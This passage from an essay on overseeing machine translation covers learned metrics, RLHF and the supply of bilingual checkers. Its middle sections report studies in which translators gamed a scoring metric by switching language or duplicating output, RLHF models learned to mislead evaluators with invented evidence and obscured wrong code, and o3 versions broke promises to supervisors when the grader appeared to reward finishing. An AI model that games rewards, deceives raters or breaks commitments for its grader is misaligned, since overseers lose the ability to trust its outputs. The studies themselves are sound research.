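People who check translations can often reject one without being able to supply the right version. A Spanish-speaking receptionist might see that a letter has lost its warning about fever but be unable to confirm that the drug names are right. Even the monolingual parent who takes no tablets can rule out "your tablets". But unlike a multiple-choice question, a translation has no short list of options, so any number of wrong versions remain after someone rejects one. Yin and colleagues' formula also estimates only how often a system is right overall, not which of its answers are right. If a clinic could turn its translation problems into multiple-choice questions, the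 method might help it choose between two systems, but the staff would still have to decide which letters to send to the bilingual.

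## Training a translator on the approval of people who cannot check it

A parent who can't check a translation may still get a good one, because the system learned from translations by people who knew both languages.

The *training signal*, meaning whatever developers train a translation system to match or earn, affects which errors the system makes, and a user's ability to check translations affects whether they catch those errors. Today's monolingual users can't check the output, but people who know both languages shaped it. If developers rewarded a system for pleasing monolingual users, nobody involved in training or using it would know whether a translation was right. People who train an AI model on their approval of answers they can't judge are in the same position, as are the developers in Christiano's Klingon example, who have no bilingual translations to learn from.

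### How a score takes the translators' place

Many developers now add a second stage of training, called *reinforcement learning*, in which the system writes its own translations and receives a reward for each. According to *RIVAL* (2025), early versions based the reward on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one. Later researchers tried human feedback. Google's TranslateGemma first learns to imitate example translations and then trains on several automatic scores at once (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). One of these scores comes from MetricX, a program that predicts how many error points a professional would give a translation, from 0 (best) to 25 (worst).

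MetricX learned from people's grades, so some bilingual judgement still reaches the translator, but only second-hand. The program can be wrong about translations unlike those it learned from, and reinforcement learning tends to find such translations:

1. The system writes several translations of the same sentence.
2. The scoring program grades each one.
3. Training makes the translations that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.
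4. The system writes new translations, which now include more of whatever scored well, and the cycle repeats.

A common version of step 3 gives each translation a weight:

weight = (its score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a system writes eight translations and a program grades them, with 0 as a perfect score. The seven correct translations score −4 each, and the one wrong translation scores −2. Training then gives the wrong translation a weight of about +2.6 and each correct one about −0.4, so it encourages the error and discourages the correct translations. A program that grades ordinary translations well can therefore still be a poor reward, because training amplifies its rare mistakes.

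Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, saw this happen to LLaMAX, an open model that translates about 100 languages. They trained it on news sentences without translations, using MetricX as the reward, and then added two checks. One tested whether the output was in the requested language, and the other matched words in the source with words in the translation to penalise omissions and additions.

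| Training | Output in the wrong language | Average length (tokens) | Overlap with human translations | Learned quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

The human translations averaged 62 tokens (pieces of text). The learned score in the last column comes from xCOMET, which Liu and colleagues adjusted to give the minimum score to any translation in the wrong language. MetricX doesn't detect whether a translation is in the right language, so a good Korean translation could score high when the user had asked for Chinese. A much smaller model exploited MetricX differently, by writing every translation twice. MetricX treated the second copy as a human reference that the first one matched perfectly.

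Any reader would notice a translation written in Korean instead of Chinese. The third row of the table is more worrying, because the learned score improved while overlap with human translations fell. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content, which a monolingual reader could easily miss.

With both checks in place, training improved the translations. Human judges preferred the new model's translations from Azerbaijani into Portuguese 42% of the time and the original's 24% of the time. For English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. Training on a flawed score can therefore still improve a system a lot, but Liu and colleagues had to find the flaws before they could correct for them.

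### When the score improves and the translation doesn't

Choosing among finished translations can have a similar effect without any further training. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored best. Experts then marked the errors in these and in Gemini's ordinary output. In this table, lower numbers are better:

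| | Ordinary output | Chosen by MetricX | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MetricX error score**, average of 14 language pairs | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| **Expert error score** | | | |
| Chinese reviews into English | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Chinese manuals into English | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.98 |
| English news into German | 1.95 | 3.47 | 3.28 |
| English speech into German | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.60 |

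MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that scores a translation using only the source and the translation itself. MetricX was used to compare each translation with the other candidates. According to MetricX's own scores, choosing translations this way removed more than half the errors. But the experts found no general improvement, and for Chinese into English they found the translations chosen by MetricX significantly worse than the ordinary ones.

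In the Chinese reviews, translations selected using MetricX had fewer fluency errors than ordinary output (0.22 points, down from 0.51) but more accuracy errors (2.36, up from 1.23). Accuracy got worse for most language pairs, though it improved for English reviews translated into German. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the scores reward fluent but inaccurate translations.

In one example, a seller says in Chinese that an order hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX selected a translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It gave this version 0.26 error points and the ordinary translation 0.66, while an expert gave them 11 and 1. MetricX was comparing the candidates with each other and not with the Chinese, so a mistake that many of them shared could still score well.

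Checking the result with a different learned metric doesn't solve the problem. Experts rated MetricX-QE's choices worse than ordinary output, but xCOMET and several other learned metrics scored them higher. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that using one learned metric to choose translations also inflated the scores from related metrics compared with human ratings.

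Using several metrics together to choose the translation worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by a varied set of metrics and took the one with the best average rank. Experts judged these translations significantly better than ordinary output. In the Chinese example, other metrics gave the out-of-stock version lower scores, so it did not get the best average rank.

The 2025 WMT competition, the field's main annual contest, showed a similar gap between scores and human judgement. Its organisers warned in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic scores might favour systems that use such scores to choose their output. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi,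 Artemova and colleagues (2025) then reported that professional annotators had placed it considerably lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 15 pairs the annotators judged.

Anyone who relied on the automatic ranking would have picked the wrong winner. This doesn't prove that Shy-hunyuan-MT's training exploited the metrics, and it was still the best of the smaller, openly available systems. The organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which systems people would evaluate, so they might have excluded a good system that had poor automatic scores.

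### If the raters see only fluency

MetricX at least learned from grades by people who could judge accuracy. Suppose instead that developers reward a system with ratings from English speakers who know no Spanish. It has to translate the Spanish leaflet's advice not to stop taking the tablets even if you feel better. The raters score three English versions for fluency:

| English version | Rating out of 5 | Share of output before training | Share after training |
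|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not leave off to take the tablets although you feel better." | 2 | 60% | 7% |
| "Keep taking the tablets even if you feel better." | 5 | 20% | 46.5% |
| "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better." | 5 | 20% | 46.5% |

The starting shares and ratings are invented. The last column assumes a common kind of training that rewards high ratings but also penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. When the two count equally, the result is

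new share ∝ old share × e^rating

The average rating rises from 3.2 to 4.8, while the share of correct translations falls from 80% to 53%. The raters would reasonably think that training had worked. They don't want wrong translations, but they rate a smooth wrong translation above an awkward correct one and the same as a smooth correct one.

### Language models that became more convincing

Real people's approval rose in much the same way in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's approval. The researchers used RLHF to train a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. They also trained a model to write programs, rewarding it for passing two simple tests because people checking programs tended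 to write simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
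| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. The question-answering model had always invented evidence for some wrong answers, but after training the evidence was more persuasive and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all the evaluators' tests, whereas before training they had typically failed the first one.

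The evaluators spent as long on the trained models' work as on the originals', and the programmers wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't careless. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the problem either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often.

These models were small by today's standards, and people with more time might have done better. But the evaluators could read the passage or run the program, so they were more like bilinguals in a hurry than monolingual users. People who can't read the source are even less likely to notice that a system has learned to please them.

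### Models that act on what the grader wants

A model can pick up persuasive habits without any idea of who is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a stronger tendency, which they call *reward-seeking*. A reward-seeking model acts on its belief about what its grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

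Such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers changed what they taught the model about what its grader and developer wanted. They trained one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

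| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether the grader appeared to reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. So did 14 coding tests in which the grader had a harmless preference, such as for single or double quotation marks, though the trend was weak or unclear in some. Extra training that taught gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

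The o3 versions had received no safety training, so they aren't the model OpenAI released, and none of the tests involved translation. But a translator could in principle develop the same tendency. If it learned that bilingual graders check medical letters closely, it might keep every warning in those and write smooth, careless translations of everything else.

Højmark and colleagues explain why this would be hard to train away. The usual remedy for a bad habit is to add training examples in which it lowers the score. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on the new examples too, so they don't penalize this habit.

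### What bilingual checks can correct

The obvious reply is that translation has bilinguals, and developers can use them. In the example with the tablets, suppose a bilingual checks a random 10% of the translations during training and takes 30 points off any that are wrong. That costs the wrong version an average of 3 points, the same as its advantage in fluency over the awkward right one. Its share after training drops from 46.5% to 4%, and the smooth right version rises to 83%. The general condition for a wrong translation to earn less than a right one is

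share checked × share of errors caught × penalty > the wrong version's advantage in ratings

If the bilingual noticed only half the errors, 16% of the output would still be wrong. The checks also have to be unpredictable, or the system could learn to be accurate only where someone is likely to look.

Expert evaluation that plays no part in training can show that something is wrong with a system, as the human judgements at WMT did, but it can't correct the system. The developer has to change the reward or hold back the system. The evaluation also has to remain separate from training, so Yudkowsky's warning against too many attempts at sandwiching applies here too.

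Going back to imitating bilingual translations would avoid only some of these problems, because developers often use automatic scores to choose which translations to imitate. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 English–Chinese examples that MetricX-QE had picked from 10 million. The model's MetricX-QE error score was 2.44, compared with 3.93 when the examples were picked at random, but its overlap with human translations, measured in short runs of characters, was slightly lower. Most other scores improved, so the selection probably helped, though by less than the change in MetricX-QE score suggests.

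Imitation also limits a system to roughly the quality of the translations it copies. At WMT, professional translations reached the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, which gives developers a good reason to reward better output instead of copying what people wrote. For Icelandic, however, the professional translation beat the best system by 20 points out of 100, so a system could still learn a great deal by copying professional translations.

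## The supply of people able to check translations

Bilingual people write the translations that systems learn from, grade their output, and find unsuspected errors through spot checks. If machine translation gives people less reason to learn languages or become translators, it could gradually reduce the number of people who can do this work.

Some people who can check translations learned a language at school or university, some trained for years as translators or interpreters, and others grew up in bilingual families. Free translation apps might lead students to drop French or agencies to halve translators' rates, but they won't stop children from learning Somali from their parents.

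People who know a second language differ in how well they can check translations. In the museum experiment, misleading translations fooled even visitors who knew some Spanish, so most people who take a language for a year or two will never be good checkers. Enrolment in language courses matters mainly because some students become translators, teachers or fluent speakers.

### Language students

The Modern Language Association, an American scholarly body, periodically counts university enrolments in languages other than English. According to Language Magazine, these enrolments fell by 16.6% between 2016 and 2021, the largest fall in the history of the census. *Enrollments in Languages Other than English* (Looney and Lusin, 2019) reported a fall of 9.2% between 2013 and 2016. SRAS, which runs study-abroad programmes, puts the total decline since the 2009 peak at 29%, which implies a fall of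 about 6% between 2009 and 2013.

| Period | Fall in enrolments | Average fall per year | Google Translate's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2013 | About 6% | 1.6% | Statistical |
| 2013–2016 | 9.2% | 3.2% | Statistical |
| 2016–2021 | 16.6% | 3.6% | Neural |

The decline began in the era of statistical translation, and most of its acceleration came before Google moved to neural networks. The early systems may have put off some students, but other causes were probably more important. *Ivory Tower of Babel* (2026), from ACTA, a group that campaigns on university standards, notes that the federal government cut the Education Department's budgets for international programmes and language studies by 40% in 2011. Only 11% of institutions require students to reach at least an intermediate level in a language. The last period also includes the Covid-19 pandemic, and college enrolment as a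 whole was falling, though only about half as fast.

The latest census listed on the page for the MLA's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* is from autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show how language models have affected enrolment.

Britain has more recent figures. ALL (2026), the Association for Language Learning, compared this year's entries for A-levels, which students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland usually take at 18, with those of earlier years:

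| Subject | Entries in 2026 | Change since 2025 | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6,888 | +0.4% | −17.6% |
| German | 2,294 | +3.1% | −24.4% |
| Spanish | 8,434 | +1.3% | −2.2% |
| Other modern languages | 6,944 | +4.1% | −16.2% |
| All subjects | 906,425 | +2.7% | +12.6% |

A-level language entries rose in 2026, when free translation was better than ever. This is some evidence that translation tools are not driving students away, but the rises were small, and entries in French and Spanish grew more slowly than A-level entries as a whole.

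French entries at GCSE, the exams pupils take at about 16, fell by 5.4% this year. The British Council (2026) links the decline in languages to school policy, including the removal of the EBacc, a performance measure that encouraged schools to enter pupils for a language. According to Semantron (2025), a school journal, England made languages optional at GCSE in 2004, two years before Google Translate began.

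Machine translation can also reduce enrolment when students' interest in languages is unchanged, because universities may cut the programmes. The Conversation reports that some universities in English-speaking countries have used translation apps as an argument for dismantling their language programmes.

### Translators' jobs and pay

The evidence that machine translation has affected professionals is stronger. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that translators and interpreters held 73,900 jobs in 2025, including self-employed work. Slator reported the Bureau's 2023 figure as 78,300, so the total fell by about 6% in two years. In 2016 there were 68,200 jobs, and the Bureau expected 80,300 by 2026, according to another Slator report. It now expects only 75,400 by 2035. It forecasts about 6,000 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

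Median pay for employees was $60,170 in May 2025, only 0.4% more than a year earlier. That is 18% above the median for all occupations, down from 25% in 2016. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' typical wages are now below the whole-economy average. Both could be true if the newspaper's average is the mean, which very high earners pull up. The article also reports that translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak.

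The wage figures exclude freelancers, who have probably done worse. The Financial Times cites an index in which new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with similar freelancers in construction design before and after the release, and found that ChatGPT reduced the translators' jobs by 9.0%. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research which found that Google Translate's gradual rollout across language pairs reduced routine translation jobs by 13% to 20%.

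An earlier study found no such decline. OECD's *Not lost in translation* examined online job advertisements in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. Translation apps had not reduced the number of advertisements for language professionals, according to *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) by Lightcast, the company that supplied the data. But the data end three years before ChatGPT was released.

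Many translators now earn their living from post-editing, and agencies pay less for it than for translation. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its rate from $5 per minute of video to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. At the new rate, a subtitler has to work more than three times as fast to earn as much per hour. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, said that thorough checking is two or three times harder than translating.

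Low pay could therefore weaken checking even if the checkers are well qualified. A hurried post-editor may read the Czech and look at the English only when something seems odd. They would then miss errors that read fluently in Czech, just as a monolingual reader would.

Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, reports that interpreters employed by LanguageLine Solutions have also complained of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

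Beginners may be finding it harder to enter the translation profession. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes four translators' experiences. Typical rates for written translation have fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. New translators used to gain experience from large numbers of cheap, simple jobs. Clients now want translators with years of experience, and the remaining simple jobs pay too little for beginners to easily build a career on.

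*AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports a talk by Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing. According to Peng, machines now do nearly 30% of Chinese companies' translation tasks without human editing, and people edit the machine's output in about another 40%. Yet China's translation workforce is growing by 0.9% a year. In the United States, the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, a leading translation school, will close its in-person graduate programmes in 2027. Many commentators blame AI, though the article gives no direct evidence for this.

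### Isolating the effect of Google Translate

Translators' jobs could decline for reasons unrelated to machine translation. In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey tried to isolate its effect by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. Google Translate became a phone app in 2010, and its uptake varied by area. Translator employment grew more slowly in the areas that used the app most, as would be expected if the app were replacing translators.

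An area with a weak economy might use more free tools and hire fewer translators, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that affects how much people use Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both methods supported their conclusion.

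In an essay about the study, Frey estimates that widespread machine translation prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. If the Bureau's figure of 78,300 jobs for 2023 is comparable, there would otherwise have been about 36% more jobs that year. The researchers also analysed millions of job advertisements and found that, in areas that used machine translation more, fewer asked for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering.

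In *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, Gomes reports several objections from the founder of a company that sells translation software. The study measures interest in Google Translate through searches, but most searchers are ordinary people, and companies buy most professional translation. Agencies often use freelancers they already know, so they don't advertise every job. Some work may also have moved abroad.

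Searches are a rough measure of use, but random errors in such a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is. The possibility that work moved abroad matters more for the supply of checkers, because replacing a translator in Ohio with one in Brazil removes an American job without reducing the number of checkers worldwide. The estimate of 28,000 also assumes that areas with little use of Google Translate show what would have happened elsewhere without it, which is uncertain because clients can buy translations from another part of the country.

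Above all, the study measures demand for language skills, not how many people have them. A translator who changes jobs can still read both languages. Some translators move into technical work in the language industry, where *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) finds employment fairly healthy.

### Do post-editors lose their skills?

Translators who stay in work might still get worse at translating. In the position paper *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers who correct machine output no longer spend those hours practising their craft, so their skills decline. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) also discusses deskilling, and the translators it studied worried about losing work to non-experts with AI tools. Neither paper measures translators' skills.

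*A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) measured trainees' performance. Ordinary translation training improved their post-editing, even without specific training in it, and improved it more than their translation from scratch. Practice at translating therefore seems to help people check translations, but this doesn't show that people who stop translating become worse at checking. Post-editing might maintain that skill, since it involves looking for errors all day.

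The evidence is too limited to say whether working translators are losing the ability to check translations. A useful study would follow, over several years, people who mainly translate and people who mainly post-edit, and regularly test how many serious errors each group finds.

The workforce can also become less skilled even if no individual translator's skills decline. Experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse to post-edit, and as they leave, less experienced people take the work. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (2026) finds only a limited correlation between experience and income, so experienced subtitlers may have little financial reason to stay. *Love's labour's found?* (Penet, Walker and Lambert, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of 216 British freelance translators. Many were dissatisfied with their earnings and prospects, but most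 still found the work fulfilling, which may keep some in the profession.

### How checkers could become scarce

Machine translation could reduce the supply of checkers through the following steps:

1. A usable translation becomes almost free.
2. Clients pay less for human translation, and employers ask for language skills less often.
3. Some students decide that the extra pay no longer justifies years of study.
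4. Universities close small courses, and schools find it harder to recruit language teachers. People who still want to learn have fewer opportunities.
5. Translators retire, and fewer newcomers replace them.
6. People translate much more text because it costs so little, so there is more to check.

There is good evidence that demand for translators has fallen. It's much less clear that this puts students off, since enrolments were already declining for other reasons. The British Council (2026), commenting on the A-level results, said recruiting qualified language teachers remained a significant problem, but it didn't blame translation tools.

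Clients who read only one language can't easily tell careful checking from careless checking, so they have little reason to pay more for better work. A shortage of checkers may therefore not raise pay enough to attract new people. Even if pay did rise, training new specialists would take years.

An invented example shows how slowly the number of checkers might change:

checkers next year = checkers this year × (1 − share who leave) + new checkers

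Suppose a country has 10,000 checkers. Each year 8% leave, close to the rate implied by the Bureau's figures for American translators, and 800 newcomers replace them. Then recruitment halves to 400 a year. Each checker can handle 1,000 pages a year. The amount of machine-translated text starts at 100 million pages and grows by 15% a year.

| Years after recruitment halves | Checkers | Share of pages they can check | Share if recruitment had stayed at 800 |
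|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9,600 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 8,295 | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 7,172 | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 5,943 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

After a year, the country has lost only 4% of its checkers, so the halving of recruitment would barely show in employment figures. The number of checkers eventually settles at 5,000. But most of the fall in coverage comes from the growing volume of text, and would happen even if recruitment stayed the same.

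The choice of what to check matters more than the total number of checkers. Most translations are low-stakes, and better systems make fewer errors. The number of checks a random audit needs depends on how rare the errors are, not on the volume of text. But each language and type of text needs its own audit, so a country with plenty of checkers could still have nobody to audit drug instructions in Somali.

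### Bilingual families and new learners

Migration and bilingual families produce people who can check translations, regardless of what translators earn. More British students took an A-level in one of the "other modern languages" this year than in French. At GCSE, 72.8% of entries in these languages earned one of the top three grades, compared with 30.2% in French (ALL, 2026). Many of the pupils who took these other languages had probably learned them at home. The figures cover only languages with an exam, so they miss many bilingual children.

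People who grow up with two languages can't necessarily check every text well. A person may speak Vietnamese with their parents but read it poorly, or know medical terms only in English. Relatives may also have an interest in the result, as the daughter who compared the Arabic and English letters in the British tribunal case might have had. Many families stop using a language after a generation or two, so the supply of bilingual checkers depends partly on continued migration.

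Machine translation may also create some new bilinguals, since many people use Google Translate to learn or practise a language. Rajpal cites research in which freelancers used AI to explore unfamiliar skills, though they didn't trust it as their main teacher. People also learn languages for reasons that have little to do with pay. American enrolments in Korean rose 38.3% between 2016 and 2021, while those in most other languages fell, according to Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023). The rise probably had more to do with Korean music and television than with the job market.

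Other kinds of AI oversight have no equivalent of bilingual families. Rajpal describes programmers moving from writing code to reviewing what AI writes, much as translators moved to post-editing. Children don't learn to review code at home the way they learn a language, so if companies stop hiring junior programmers, they may later struggle to find experienced reviewers.

### Languages and specialisms without enough checkers

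Formal training is shrinking in some of the languages for which officials have had trouble checking translations. Slator's *US Language Course Enrollment Declines* reports that American institutions lost 80 Arabic programmes and 105 Chinese ones, though French and German lost more. Enrolment fell in 101 less commonly taught languages, including 20 Indigenous American languages that no institution offered in autumn 2021. For languages like these, nearly all potential checkers come from the communities that speak them.

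Machine translation also tends to be worst in languages with little training text, and most of the world's more than 6,000 languages are in this group. In the Seattle study, the Somali translations were by far the worst of the four languages. A hospital might find many Somali speakers nearby but few who can read medical instructions in both English and Somali.

Specialists are still in demand in some fields. One of the Chinese translators runs a company that specialises in medicine, where high-end interpreting can now bring in 8,000 yuan a day, compared with 3,500 for a day's interpreting in 2017. But she entered the profession in 2011, when there was plenty of work for beginners. Someone starting today has fewer simple jobs to learn from, so a shortage of medical specialists may not appear until her generation retires.

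## How translation services keep checkers competent

A translation service with plenty of bilingual staff can still check its work badly if they are rushed, out of practice or unsure what counts as a serious error. Services try to prevent this with second readers, exams, shared error categories and spot checks, but clients are often reluctant to pay for them.

### A second person who reads both texts

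The main international standard for translation companies is ISO 17100, which dates from 2015. Barros (2017), in *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services*, sets out its requirements one by one. Three of them concern checking:

1. The translator checks the whole translation for omissions and other errors.
2. A second person, the *reviser*, compares it with the source and corrects it.
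3. A project manager confirms that it meets the client's specifications before delivery.

A translator needs a degree in translation, a degree in another field plus two years of full-time experience, or five years of full-time experience. A reviser needs the same, plus experience translating or revising in the subject.

The price a client pays for a translation includes the reviser's work. Strandvik (2017) reports in *Evaluation of outsourced translations* that the European Commission's translation service allowed 40% as much time for revising a page as for translating it, so revision is a large extra cost.

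Barros, a senior reviser at the UN, found that the UN's language services in New York met this requirement only in part. A second person revised the work of junior translators, but experienced translators checked their own. Barros also questioned three private companies that had gained the ISO certificate, and compulsory revision was one of the hardest changes they reported making.

Under its policy, the UN spends money where errors are probably most common. It also trains future revisers, which Barros describes as the main purpose of revision there. But an experienced translator who misreads a sentence may easily misread it again when checking their own translation.

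A cheaper option is for the second person to read only the translation. The American Translators Association's *Revision and Its Kin* warns that this compromises quality. Even a bilingual reviser is in the same position as a monolingual user if they never look at the source.

### When the post-editor is the only checker

ISO 17100 doesn't cover machine translation followed by post-editing. A separate 2017 standard, ISO 18587, covers "full, human post-editing" (ISO, 2017). Crossley explains in *ISO 18587* that full post-editing should produce a translation comparable to a human one, while light post-editing has a lower quality target. Post-editors need the same skills as translators under ISO 17100, and must also know what kinds of errors machine translation systems commonly make.

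In its full post-editing service, the translation company tolingo treats the machine as the translator and the post-editor as the second reader. Its light post-editing service has no second reader. Balbo writes in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* that experts disagree about whether post-editing should count as revision or as an unrevised first translation.

Whether post-editing counts as revision or as a first translation affects how many people read the source. Under ISO 17100, both the translator and a reviser read the source of a human translation. If post-editing a machine translation counts as revision, only the post-editor reads the source, and they may accept the machine's misreading of a sentence. If it counts as a first translation, another person still has to revise it, and the client loses some of the savings that made machine translation attractive.

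ISO 18587 is also under revision. The German standards body DIN (2026) opened a draft for public comment until 11 November 2026. The draft's new title refers to "non-human translation output". Crossley reports that the revision gives more weight to customers' requirements and risk assessment. A monolingual client can say how much an error would matter, but not whether the source contains words that a machine is likely to mistranslate.

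Balbo also reports complaints that ISO 17100's qualification rules are Eurocentric and unsuited to languages with few resources. A capable Somali speaker may never qualify as a reviser if there is no Somali translation degree nearby and little full-time work. Relaxing the rules would let more people check translations, but companies would then need another way to judge who is competent.

### Do people miss more errors in fluent drafts?

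Yamada, in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, repeated a 2014 experiment after Google changed its technology. Japanese students of English corrected a machine translation of the same 486-word text about Steve Jobs:

| | Statistical system, 2014 | Neural system, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
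| Average number corrected | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Share corrected | 77.7% | 68% |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

Students working on the newer, more fluent draft missed a larger share of the major errors than students working on the older one, but their finished translations contained fewer than half as many major errors. They did not find the work easier. The newer draft had only ten errors, so one especially difficult error could account for much of the difference in the share missed.

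*Beyond Human-Only*, the Google study that found more benefit from editing poor translations, also shows what happened to major errors. Professionals edited three English–German translations of the same 460 passages, and other experts marked the errors before and after:

| Draft | Major errors before | After human editing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average machine translation system | 470 | 276 | −41.3% |
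| GPT-4, the best system | 211 | 202 | −4.3% |
| Professional human translation | 263 | 256 | −2.7% |

The middle column follows from the other two. The changes are net, so they include any errors that the editors introduced.

The edited GPT-4 translation had fewer major errors than the human translation, and *Beyond Human-Only* assumes that post-editing costs about 60% as much as translating from scratch, so clients have good reason to choose it. But almost all of the advantage came from GPT-4's draft. Editors changed 68% of its passages and removed a net nine major errors, though they increased the share of passages with no errors at all from 33.5% to 45.7%.

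The last row is close to what ISO 17100 requires, which is a professional translation revised by a second professional. Revision was assumed to add 60% to the cost, and it reduced the number of major errors from 263 to 256. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but a further round of human revision brought no clear benefit. For Chinese-to-English translation, both rounds helped slightly.

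Results were more mixed when a language model, Google's Gemini, revised the translations. It removed a net 73 major errors from the human translation but added 18 to GPT-4's. A second checker seems to help most when it tends to make different mistakes from the translator. A human reviser may therefore be more useful for machine translations than these small net changes suggest, especially where the machine's errors could be dangerous.

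Neither experiment tests whether people who had just translated a passage from scratch would notice more errors in a machine's version of it. That would require giving the same people similar passages under both conditions. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), professional translators produced worse finished texts when the machine's draft was worse, which is a reason not to prefer clumsy drafts just because their errors stand out.

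### What the European Commission checks

The European Commission's translation service produced about 2.5 million pages in 2025 and had 1,895 staff, according to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025* (2026). The Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) lists 1,944 staff for 2024. In-house staff produced 64% of the 2025 output, and contractors produced the other 36%, which in-house staff check and evaluate.

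According to Strandvik, a quality manager at the service, staff revised a 10% sample of each outsourced translation and graded it on a five-point scale. Better grades moved a contractor up the ranking that determined who got new work. The service awarded contracts based 70% on quality and 30% on price, which gave contractors some protection from having to offer the lowest price.

Under the contracts that ran from 2012 to 2016, almost 95% of these translations were graded "good" or "very good". Yet staff also checked two thirds of the outsourced pages beyond the sample. Some of this was sensible caution about draft laws and other high-risk documents. The EU's Court of Justice revises outsourced translations of its rulings in full for the same reason.

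The grades were also too generous. The service allowed evaluators only 10% of the time needed to translate a page, compared with 40% for revision, so anyone who evaluated thoroughly looked unproductive. Some checked less carefully and gave the contractor the benefit of the doubt. Others gave good grades to translations that were a useful starting point but needed correcting throughout, or graded generously because they sympathised with freelancers' working conditions.

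An AI developer could have the same problem if it judged reviewers by how many outputs they reviewed. One warning sign would be reviewers approving nearly every output but rechecking any they plan to use themselves.

Most machine translation at the Commission does not go through this system. The Commission's own tool, eTranslation, processed 890 million pages in 2025, about 356 for every page from the translation service. The Commission provides these raw translations to its staff and other eligible users, and professional translators can use them as drafts. The translation service decides how much checking an official translation needs, but users of raw translations must decide for themselves, and they may not be able to read the source.

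### Making judgements comparable

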